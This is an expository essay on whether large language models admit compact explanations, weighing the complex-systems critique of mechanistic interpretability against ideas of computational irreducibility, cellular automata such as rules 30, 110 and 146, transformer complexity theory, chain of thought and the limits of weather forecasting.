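# Do Language Models Have Short Explanations? Computational Irreducibility and the Comparison with Weather, Ecosystems and Cells

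## The argument that language models have no short explanation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are each built on one. Engineers can read every number in the program and repeat all its arithmetic, but they usually cannot say why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers disagree about whether that will change. Some hope for compact explanations, which are descriptions far shorter than the model that still let a person predict some stated class of its behavior. Others think a language model, like the weather, an ecosystem or a living cell, has so many interacting parts that no such description exists.

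### How a language model works

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a language model as a neural network that takes in tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. A surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the text is a complete essay or piece of software. Many current models produce a chain of thought before the answer. Because this text goes back in as input, later steps can build on earlier ones.

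The network is a long calculation arranged in layers, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. Its weights are numbers fixed by training. Its activations are numbers computed during each forward pass from the weights and the input text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the dimensions of the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers, and each layer takes in 7,168 activations for every token. Only 49 billion of the weights are used for any one token. Most of the rest are in blocks called experts, and each layer sends a token through just 6 of its 384 specialized experts.

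Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random values. The network processes a stretch of real text, and at each point a program computes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* shrinks. Calculus then supplies, for all the weights at once, the rate at which the loss would change if a given weight rose slightly, and the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

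new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss averaged over a batch of text, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight w, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and DeepSeek used a refined version of it on 33 trillion tokens. Each step used at most 94.4 million tokens, so training took at least about 350,000 steps. Further training on chosen examples, and with rewards for good answers, then turns the model into an assistant.

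During training, the network acquires internal patterns that no engineer put there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of image networks, whose early layers may come to detect edges while deeper layers combine the edges into faces. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for such patterns. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines its aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognizable, such as words ending in "-ing", and for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together carry out a task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025),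 the field assumes that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain what the network does, and that a sparse subset of the network runs that algorithm. Success would give greater assurance about how AI systems behave, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

### The argument from complex systems

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the bet is a bad one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, so he also cares about the risks that worry interpretability researchers.

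Their argument starts by defining a complex system as a huge number of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. "Nonlinear" means that effects are not proportional to their causes, so nobody can predict what two changes will do together by adding up their separate effects. Such systems have emergent properties, which a handful of the same components would not show. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that language models fit this description because the pioneers of deep learning discovered that more complex networks are more powerful, and that the same complexity makes the networks opaque.

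The next premise comes from how scientists work. When a system has too many parts to trace, researchers study collective patterns or statistics instead. Meteorologists do not forecast by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. People often cannot explain even their own decisions. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who picks one parking spot over the next without knowing why. They see no reason to assume that an AI's reasoning follows steps a human could understand.

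They also worry that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out edge cases, because it would have to be vastly smaller than the file of weights. These are the odd inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and they are often the dangerous ones. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, made the related point that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. From these arguments, and from a decade of interpretability methods that in their view raised hopes and then disappointed, they conclude that the field should get less money. They prefer top-down work such as representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this approach look for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with, say, honesty,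 and then strengthen or weaken them.

This is reasonable advice about where to start, but a much weaker case that explanation from the parts upward must fail, because hardly anyone is attempting the project that the comparison with molecules describes. Features and circuits already summarize many neurons. In *against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Vaintrob grants that understanding an AI completely, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable. But an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without knowing the crystal structure of the steel, because the small scale affects the large one only through a few well-understood quantities such as heat and strain. Vaintrob suggests that trained networks may separate into levels in a similar way, though as a plausible story, not a forecast.

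The distinction between bottom-up and top-down is also less clear in practice than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. One reader of their article reported an experiment on a small model, with three billion weights, given extra training on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of 15 features that this training had introduced in one layer, 13 had almost no effect on the model's predictions. But when the reader grouped features that tended to become active together, three of the five groups had effects two to seven times as large as the best single feature's. This is one small result, but it shows how someone can start with the parts and arrive at a higher-level description.

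The argument is also in tension with some of its own evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a model often keeps most of its overall behavior after someone removes entire layers, and they take this to show that organization matters more than individual components. They may be right, but a model with layers missing is also a shorter description of the original, so the finding is weak evidence against the idea that shortening must fail. They could reply that removing layers also loses the edge cases, but the top-down summaries they favor can lose edge cases too. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay in favor of seeking physics-like laws for neural networks, argued that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to break its safety rules, a single variable averaged over millions of weights will not reveal that weakness.

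### Five claims in one

"Language models are complex systems, so they have no short explanation" can mean at least five things. Hendrycks and Hiscott rely mainly on three: that the useful laws lie at a higher level, that no short description exists, and that a human mind could not hold the explanation. Comparisons with weather and ecosystems tend to add two more, irreducibility and chaos. Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability* centers on irreducibility.

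A system is **irreducible** if nobody can reach its result faster than by running it. Some rules for repeatedly recoloring a row of black and white cells seem to work this way, so that learning the thousandth row requires computing the 999 before it. The rule still fits on one line, so an irreducible process can have a short description. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who introduced the concept, writes in a passage quoted in *On AI "Black Boxes"* that finding a system's definite rules does not guarantee an easy way to predict it. Irreducibility also does not require chaos, as Beckage and colleagues, ecologists whose work Park draws on, state. For example, a digital computer restores its voltages to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, so small electrical disturbances die out, but some of the calculations it runs may have no shortcut.

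**Chaos** is the growth of tiny differences. Suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 and drop whatever is to the left of the decimal point, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If we start again from a number that differs by one trillionth, the two sequences no longer resemble each other after about forty doublings, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. Yet the value after *n* steps is just the part after the decimal point of 2ⁿ times the starting number, so anyone who knows the start exactly can calculate it without going through the steps in between. A chaotic process therefore need not be irreducible, and this one has a very short description.

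Something is **incompressible** if it has no description much shorter than itself. The standard example is a record of a million coin flips. A computer can look up flip number 500,000 immediately, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so the record is incompressible without being slow to use or unstable.

The claim about **higher-level laws** is modeled on the physics of gases, where an engineer can use pressure and temperature without tracking the paths of the molecules. In a gas so thin that its molecules never meet and only bounce off the flat walls of a box, a simple formula gives the position of any molecule at any later time, but the engineer will still prefer to use pressure. The usefulness of higher-level laws therefore does not show that the underlying details are beyond calculation. Neural networks have higher-level laws too. Scaling laws, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial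 Intelligence* (2026) describes them, relate a network's loss at the end of training to quantities such as its size and the amount of data, and they hold across many orders of magnitude. These laws are short, but they do not predict whether a particular model will be reliable in a particular situation.

Last, there are **human limits**. A country's tax code runs to thousands of pages and no official has all of it in mind, although software applies it in an instant and one more dollar of income rarely changes the bill by much. The difficulty here has more to do with the reader than with the tax code. Notes, diagrams and colleagues can help people work around these limits, but they cannot help anyone find a short description that does not exist.

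These claims need to be kept separate because some of them conflict. A good higher-level law is a compact explanation, at least of the behavior it covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that analysis at a higher level is often enough to predict what a complex system will do, so they are predicting that compact explanations of AI exist. They dispute only where researchers should look for them.

### The opposing assumption

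People who expect mechanistic interpretability to succeed also rely on an assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behavior of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". Both forms apply only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", and nobody has yet worked out what that class is.

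The threat to the principle comes from what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect what a model does but which no human could ever grasp. A model may also use many concepts that people lack but could come to understand with effort or a good translation. If the alien concepts are numerous and important, interpretability will leave much of what the model does unexplained.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for the principle and present it as a conjecture for others to prove or refute. But they do give a reason to expect at least some structure inside a trained network. To generalize, meaning to do well on data outside its training set, a network must pick up regularities in the training data. Regularity is the same thing as compressibility. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions. Networks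 trained on randomized data can memorize it but never learn to generalize. This is evidence that a language model is not like the coin flips all the way through, but it does not show that the model has an explanation we could understand. A model must also store many facts that follow from no rule, and compression does not guarantee understanding. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is no easier to understand than the document it compresses.

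Explanatory Optimism and the complex-systems argument could both be right, because they involve different standards of understanding. Explanatory Optimism allows people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools, while Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind an explanation that ideally fits into a person's short-term memory. Humans might come to understand a language model roughly as they understand the tax code, one part at a time and looking things up as they go.

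### Short for which question?

The length of an explanation depends on what it has to explain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers often care about a model's behavior on a subset of inputs, not on every possible string of text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the length also depends on how precise the explanation must be, since one precise enough to steer a model may be far too rough to guarantee anything about it.

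A narrow question about DeepSeek-V4-Pro is what makes it close an open bracket in a line of code. If one feature stayed active while the bracket was open, and a small circuit used that feature to raise the probability of a closing bracket, a few sentences would answer the question. A global question is what probability the model will give to each possible next token after any text of up to a million tokens. A complete answer has to reproduce everything the model would ever output, including every fact it has stored. A complete answer far shorter than the model's weights would therefore be a far smaller model with identical behavior.

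Arguments against short explanations are usually strongest when they concern a whole model. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", according to which any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The paper goes further and claims that a model's valuable capabilities are the ones no one can explain. But an explanation that fails on some inputs can still be right about how a model handles brackets, and the paper accepts that local, approximate findings are valuable for science and safety.

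A question can also cover many inputs and still have a short answer. In a reply to Park, one commenter observed that nobody can predict which moves AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, will make without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The questions that matter most for safety are about as coarse, such as whether a model will ever help a user build a biological weapon, which has a yes-or-no answer. Unlike the prediction about chess, a "no" has to hold for every input, so one edge case that the explanation left out is enough to make it false.

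## Cellular automata: when the only way to know the result is to run the rule

Irreducibility has the most exact mathematics behind it of any claim in the complex-systems argument, but most of that mathematics is about toy systems. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that changes in steps. A cell's new value depends only on its present value and those of its left and right neighbors. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight new values, one for each combination, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram numbered the rules by reading each list as a binary number. For example, the list for rule 110 is 01101110, the binary form of 110.

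| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 110, starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, produces 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. After many more steps, small shapes move across a regular background and collide, and nobody has found a formula for where they will be.

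Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes, largely by eye. Israeli and Goldenfeld summarize the scheme in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Class 1 rules reach a steady state from any starting row. Class 2 rules settle into repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules, such as rule 30, produce rows that seem random, and class 4 rules, such as rule 110, produce localized structures that move and interact. Wolfram conjectured from computer experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. He also argued that nature is full of irreducible systems and that this explains why physicists have so much trouble with complex systems. People who compare language models with the weather often repeat a version of this argument.

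Rule 90 has a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbors differ. If the starting row has a single 1, then row 1,024 has just two 1s, each 1,024 cells away from the starting point. For any other row, comparing the binary digits of two numbers gives the value of any cell. Simulation is much slower. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that the pattern can widen by two cells at every step, so computing *n* rows takes about *n*² cell updates, or a million for a thousand rows. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30 or rule 110.

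### Making the definition precise

Wolfram's original idea was that the only way to reach state *n* is through the *n* − 1 states before it. Zwirn and Delahaye object that this is too strict. Suppose a program runs rule 110 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swaps them back at the end. It is obviously not a shortcut, but it goes through different rows from the original, so if we took Wolfram's idea literally, the program would refute the claim that rule 110 is irreducible.

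Speed alone is not enough to define computational irreducibility. For one particular *n*, the fastest program just prints the stored answer, so the definition has to require a single program that works for every *n*. A programmer can also usually gain a constant factor on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, so "faster" has to refer to how running time grows with *n*. Even then, a program might take as long as the simulation while doing something quite different. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) gives the example of factorials. Computing *n*! takes about *n* multiplications, but a program can do them in any order, so it need not produce the factorials of smaller numbers along the way.

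The formal definition is about both the path and the speed. In the version in Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, let *f*(*n*) be the state after *n* steps and *T*(*n*) the time that the fastest possible program needs to compute it. Suppose a program writes down intermediate results *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, and suppose that one fixed converter can turn each *r*ᵢ into the true state *f*(*i*) in a time of order *T*(*i*)/*i* at most, which is roughly the average cost of a step. Then the program has followed nearly the same path as the system. The function *f* is irreducible if every program that computes it for all *n* has to follow nearly the same path in this sense. (The 2011 version allowed the converter strictly less time than this, which is too little even to swap the 0s and 1s of a whole row.)

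No program for an irreducible *f* can therefore be faster than the best simulation by more than a constant factor. Attaching the converter to any such program makes it print each true state as soon as the corresponding intermediate result appears. The *n* conversions together take a time of order *T*(*n*) at most, so the enlarged program is slower than the original by at most a constant factor. The enlarged program is itself a simulation because it lists every state in order, so the best simulation is at least as fast.

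### Which rules are irreducible?

Nobody has yet proved that any rule meets this definition, so Rules 30 and 110 are only candidates. Zwirn calls the existence of irreducible functions an open problem.

Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, describe rule 110 as the only elementary rule proved to be irreducible because of this theorem. But the theorem does not prove irreducibility in the formal sense, which concerns how many operations it takes to reach step *n*. It implies that no algorithm can tell for every starting row whether a given pattern will ever die out, which is a question about all future time. If someone found a way to compute row *n* in about *n*^1.5 operations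 instead of *n*², Cook's theorem would still be true. Cook's computations also need carefully prepared starting rows, so the theorem does not show how hard it is to predict the run from a single 1.

The fact that a process looks irreducible is only weak evidence that it is. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed powers of 2 in decimal notation and factorials as possibly irreducible, alongside rules 30 and 110. Two years later Zwirn noted that a program can compute powers of 3 without computing all the smaller ones, because 3²ⁿ is the square of 3ⁿ. Squaring four times takes 3 to 3¹⁶. Another example is Langton's ant, a marker that moves around a grid and recolors the squares it visits. On a blank grid its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. Then it starts repeating a 104-step pattern that moves it away in a straight line, and from that point anyone can calculate its position at step one trillion.

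Rule 30 has been studied more directly, because Wolfram offers prizes for answers about the column of cells below the starting 1. He asks whether the column ever becomes periodic, how often each value occurs in it, and how much work it takes to compute the *n*th entry. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) leaves these questions open but rules out some easy shortcuts. It shows that a machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to read the binary digits of *n*, from last to first, and output the *n*th entry. A theorem by Jen, cited in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026), shows that from a finite starting pattern at most one column can ever become periodic. Nobody knows whether such a column exists. These results are consistent with irreducibility but far from proving it.

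Even if someone proves rule 110 irreducible, its mechanism will still fit into eight bits. The millionth row also has a short description, consisting of the rule, the starting cell and the number one million, but computing the row from that description takes a long time. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced the term "logical depth" for roughly this, the time the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. The record of coin flips, by contrast, is incompressible but has little depth.

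Finding something like the table for rule 110 inside a language model would be a major discovery in interpretability. It would show that the model had a short mechanism, although it might disappoint anyone who wanted forecasts, since they would still have to run the rule to get them.

### Asking coarser questions

People rarely need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a simpler rule could predict a summary of the row. They required that

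*P*(*A*ᵀ(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*)) for every row *x*,

where *A* is the original rule, which they apply *T* times, and *P* is a summary that replaces each block of cells with a single value. *B* is the new rule. The equation means that running the original for *T* steps and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing first and applying *B* once. When it holds, anyone interested only in the summary can forget the original row and keep applying *B*.

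Their best example is rule 146, a class 3 rule whose rows look random. If we divide a row into blocks of three cells and summarize each block as 1 if it is 111 and 0 otherwise, then three steps of rule 146 change the summary in the same way as one step of rule 128, which makes a cell 1 only if it and both its neighbors were 1. For example, the blocks 111 111 110 have the summary 1, 1, 0, so rule 128 gives 0 for the middle block. Running rule 146 on these nine cells determines seven cells after one step (1111110), five after two (11110), and the middle block after three (110). The summary of 110 is also 0.

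This always works because rule 146 produces a 1 only from 111, 100 or 001. To get three 1s side by side, three overlapping triplets must all be on that list, which requires all five cells involved to be 1s. A 100 would have to be followed by 001, and the triplet after a 001 would have to begin with 01, but no triplet on the list does. So 111 comes only from five 1s, which come only from seven, and so on. After a thousand steps, a triplet is 111 if and only if the 2,003 cells centered on it were all 1s at the start.

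This prediction about a random-looking system is exact and needs no simulation, but it carries almost no information for most starting rows. If coin flips decide the starting row, the chance that a given triplet is 111 after ten steps is 1 in 2²³, about one in eight million, so the forecast is nearly always 0. The summary also leaves out most of what happens. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a short stretch of the starting row without changing its summary, the difference spread through the detailed pattern without limit, while the summaries of the two runs stayed identical at every step.

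They found some summary of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these summaries simplify the rule very little. With blocks of six cells, they could describe rule 110 using 63 symbols instead of 64. With blocks of twelve, they needed 2,965 symbols instead of 4,096, which still leaves a complicated system. They also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 immediately. This works because rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. The summary is 1 for 01010 and 0 for any other block of five, so it is 0 everywhere after the start.

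Israeli and Goldenfeld call this last result trivial, and as a forecast it is. But it has the same form as a safety guarantee, because it rules out a certain outcome whatever the starting row. They could pick any pattern that rule 110 happens to exclude, whereas someone who wants to know whether a language model will ever help build a weapon needs an answer about that particular behavior.

A better example of a useful summary is rule 184, which can be read as a one-lane road. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Replacing each pair of cells with the number of cars in it gives a three-valued rule that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which is what a driver would want to know. However, rule 184 was never likely to be irreducible.

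The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not reduce are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right exchanged, 0 and 1 exchanged, or both. These failures may only reflect the limits of the search. There are 65,534 possible two-valued summaries for blocks of four cells, and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they lacked the computing power to find summaries for these rules, and they argue that almost every rule should have one at a large enough scale. Rule 154 is a class 2 rule, so failing to find a summary is not a reliable sign that a rule is complex.

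We can still predict some things about rule 30 without running it. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes the result that if coin flips decide the starting row, every cell at every later step is 1 with probability exactly one half. The paper's proof relies on a lemma that is false as stated, but the result is correct. After *t* steps, a cell's value depends only on 2*t* + 1 starting cells, and flipping the leftmost of these always flips the value, whatever the others are. Since the leftmost cell is set by a fair coin flip independent of the others, the later cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This result covers only random starts and does not settle anything about the run from a single 1.

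So a system can be irreducible without being unpredictable in every respect, because it may have exact laws at a coarser level. This is not much evidence that language models have such laws. Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. They could find summaries by searching because the same eight answers apply to every cell at every step, whereas a language model has different weights in every layer.

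Irreducibility may also depend on how we write a system down. Zwirn describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with reducible rules and constructed an equivalent version that appears to be irreducible. This is mildly encouraging for interpretability, because a computation that looks irreducible neuron by neuron might look simpler in terms of features. But Reisinger and colleagues started with the simple version, and it is much harder to start with a complicated system and find a simple equivalent.

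### What a single forward pass can compute

The formal definition describes what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, so it does not apply directly to a forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. For language models, theorists study the related question of what a fixed number of layers can compute as the input gets longer.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the answers in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The transformer is the type of network used in nearly all large language models. Theorists compare it with logic circuits, which are diagrams of AND, OR and NOT gates. These are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. TC⁰ is the class of problems that logic circuits can solve when the longest path from input to output stays the same length however long the input is, and the number of gates grows only polynomially, for example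 as the square or cube of the input length. The circuits may also use MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, and a gate can have any number of inputs.

The proof that transformers are in TC⁰ goes layer by layer. A circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer. The hardest part is attention, which combines information from different tokens, because it averages as many numbers as there are tokens. MAJORITY gates can do this if the numbers have a precision of about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. Since the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole transformer also has fixed depth.

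A network could apply rule 110 once per layer, so a forward pass can handle a limited number of steps. But suppose the task is to run the rule for as many steps as the row has cells. Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If TC⁰ circuits could do it, every problem in P would be solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. Most complexity theorists don't believe this, so they expect that no fixed-depth network can predict rule 110 for inputs of every length.

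But nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question in August 2026. Assumptions of this kind look less safe than they did a year ago. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in the field had assumed. In November, both companies also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Neither result decides whether TC⁰ equals P. P ≠ NP was still unproved when Aaronson wrote on November 24.

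One limit does not depend on an unproved assumption. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, explains a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about composing functions, where each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer with *L* layers must fail at composing *L* functions in this way once the input is long enough. For a model with 28 layers, however, the number of tokens required has more than 10³⁴ digits. The TC⁰ result has a similar weakness, because it describes what happens as inputs grow forever and leaves open what a particular network can do with a million tokens.

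### Chain of thought

Chain of thought removes the limit because each token a model writes becomes part of its input. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate a logic circuit with *T* gates by writing about *T* tokens, working out one gate at a time and looking back at earlier results as needed. In their experiments, chain of thought greatly improved the accuracy of shallow transformers on serial tasks such as repeated squaring and tracking a series of permutations.

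How much this helps depends on how much the model writes. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that writes a number of tokens proportional to log *n* can still solve only problems in TC⁰. With a polynomial number of tokens and an idealized form of attention, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on length, they can simulate any Turing machine, and a 2026 result extends this to the softmax attention that real models use. A model can therefore run rule 110 for as long as it has room to write out each row.

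A forward pass moves information only from lower layers to higher ones, so a calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold has to pass through the written tokens. A language model carrying out an irreducible computation would therefore have to leave a trail of intermediate results in its text, much like the trail in Zwirn's definition. The theorems do not guarantee that we could interpret the trail, since the tokens might not mean what they appear to mean.

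It is less clear how far the theory explains the behavior of real models. Kurtulush tested three fairly small models from 2024 with and without chain of thought. Chain of thought raised the smallest model's score on a set of school word problems from 23% to 91%. Across all three models, the gains were between 54 and 68 percentage points on two mathematics tests, and between 0 and 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests that rely more on knowledge.

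We would expect this pattern from the theory, but I would not put much weight on the match. Such word problems take only two to eight steps, and even the shallowest model has 28 layers. A theorem about inputs of unlimited length cannot explain why a network fails at eight steps. It seems more likely that training had not taught these models to do the steps without writing them down. The results on a programming test are also hard to fit into a simple account, because chain of thought raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29.

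### Shortcuts for serial tasks

Some tasks that seem to require many steps in a row do not. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu and colleagues studied finite-state automata, which are different from cellular automata. A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads symbols one at a time, changing state according to what it reads. For example, a two-state automaton can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by switching state whenever it reads a 1. The automaton takes 1,024 steps in a row to read a string of 1,024 symbols.

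A transformer can do it with far fewer layers. Each symbol acts as an instruction that gives the next state for every state the automaton might be in. Two neighboring instructions combine into one instruction of the same kind. If a network combines all the neighboring pairs at once, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it needs only ten rounds for 1,024 symbols. Liu and colleagues proved that such a shortcut exists for every finite-state automaton, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the input length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. In the odd-or-even example, the network can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. For other automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as somebody shuffles them, a fixed number is not enough unless another widely held assumption about complexity classes is false.

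The method does not work for rule 110. Its state is the whole row, which can be arbitrarily long, so a list of what happens to every possible state soon becomes unmanageable.

When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a range of these tasks, the networks learned shortcuts, but these were brittle and often failed on inputs that differed from the training data, such as longer ones. Someone who watched a network judge whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s might say that it switches state at every 1. That explanation is short and correctly predicts the network's answers on familiar inputs, but it is wrong about the mechanism, so it doesn't show where the network will fail.

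### A shallow computation can need a long description

A forward pass has few steps, but it can still be hard to explain. Rule 110 shows why. After *k* steps, the value of a cell depends on 2*k* + 1 cells of the starting row, so we could replace the *k* steps with a single table lookup, the shallowest possible computation. The table has 8 entries for one step, about two million for ten steps, and about 3 × 10⁶⁰ for a hundred. We know that applying the 8-entry table repeatedly gives the same result as the larger table, but if we had only the larger table, we might never notice this.

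A forward pass could be more like the table than the rule, with few steps and many stored answers. We can't tell whether it is from its membership in TC⁰, because TC⁰ limits a circuit's depth but allows a very large number of gates.

Running the model will probably always take less computation than any other way of finding the exact probabilities for a particular text. For each token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs roughly 100 billion additions and multiplications (about two for every weight it uses), which modern hardware can do in a fraction of a second. The difficulty for safety is that there are far too many possible texts to try them all.

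Whether a claim holds for all of a system's outputs is a coarse question, and irreducibility does not tell us whether such a question can be answered with little computation. Transformers with unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can answer every question of the form "will it ever write this?", and the same is true of rule 110. But we can prove that rule 110 never produces 01010 by checking the 128 possible combinations of the seven cells above it.

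## Weather: exact equations, limited forecasts

Anyone who runs rule 110 knows the starting row exactly. Weather forecasters have good equations, but they never know the exact starting state of the air, and small errors in their estimate of it eventually ruin the forecast. This makes weather the standard example of chaos, but the equations are still a short description of it.

### How forecasters predict the weather

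Weather models treat air as a fluid. At each point the fluid has a wind, a temperature, a pressure, a density and a humidity, and a handful of equations give the rates at which these change. The equations express Newton's law of motion, the conservation of mass, energy and water, and the relation between pressure, density and temperature in a gas. For example, leaving out some small terms, the eastward wind *u* of a parcel of air changes at the rate

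d*u*/d*t* = *fv* − (1/ρ) × (∂*p*/∂*x*) + *F*

Here *fv* is the effect of the Earth's rotation on the northward wind *v*, ρ is the density of the air, ∂*p*/∂*x* is the rate at which pressure rises toward the east, and *F* is friction. In words, air accelerates from high pressure toward low pressure, and the Earth's rotation curves its path.

A computer can't apply these equations at every point, so programmers divide the atmosphere into boxes. The European model behind ERA5, a widely used record of past weather, has boxes about 31 kilometers wide, stacked in roughly half a million columns around the globe. A thundercloud fits inside one box, so programmers add approximate rules for how clouds affect the box's averages. These rules make the program long, but it is still far shorter than a list of what the air is doing everywhere.

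Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure only some of the boxes, and imperfectly. To fill in the rest, forecasters look for a starting state from which the model reproduces the following hours' observations as closely as possible. They then run the model dozens of times from slightly different starting states, and call this set of runs an ensemble. If 35 of 50 runs bring rain to Paris on Thursday, the chance of rain is about 70%.

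### How errors grow

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across the problem in 1961, when he restarted a simulation using numbers from a printout that gave three decimal places instead of six. After about two simulated months, the weather in the new run no longer resembled the original. In 1963 he published a system of three equations that behaves the same way.

Suppose a forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.1°C that doubles every day, and the forecast becomes worthless when the error reaches 6.4°C. Six doublings turn 0.1 into 6.4, so the forecast lasts six days. Each tenfold improvement in instrument accuracy would add 3.3 days, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Doubling once a day is realistic. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) started a weather model from slightly different states and found that the differences doubled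 about once a day after an initial dip.

In this example, forecasting further ahead quickly gets harder, but better measurements could extend the forecast without limit. Lorenz proposed in 1969 that forecasts of the real atmosphere do have a limit, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors take 5 days to spread from weather systems 500 kilometers across to systems of 1,000 kilometers, 3 days to spread from 250 to 500 kilometers, 1.8 days from 125 to 250, and so on, with each step taking 60% as long as the one above it. An error would then reach the 1,000-kilometer systems within 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days, however small the feature where it began. Measuring smaller and smaller features would therefore extend the forecast by less and less.

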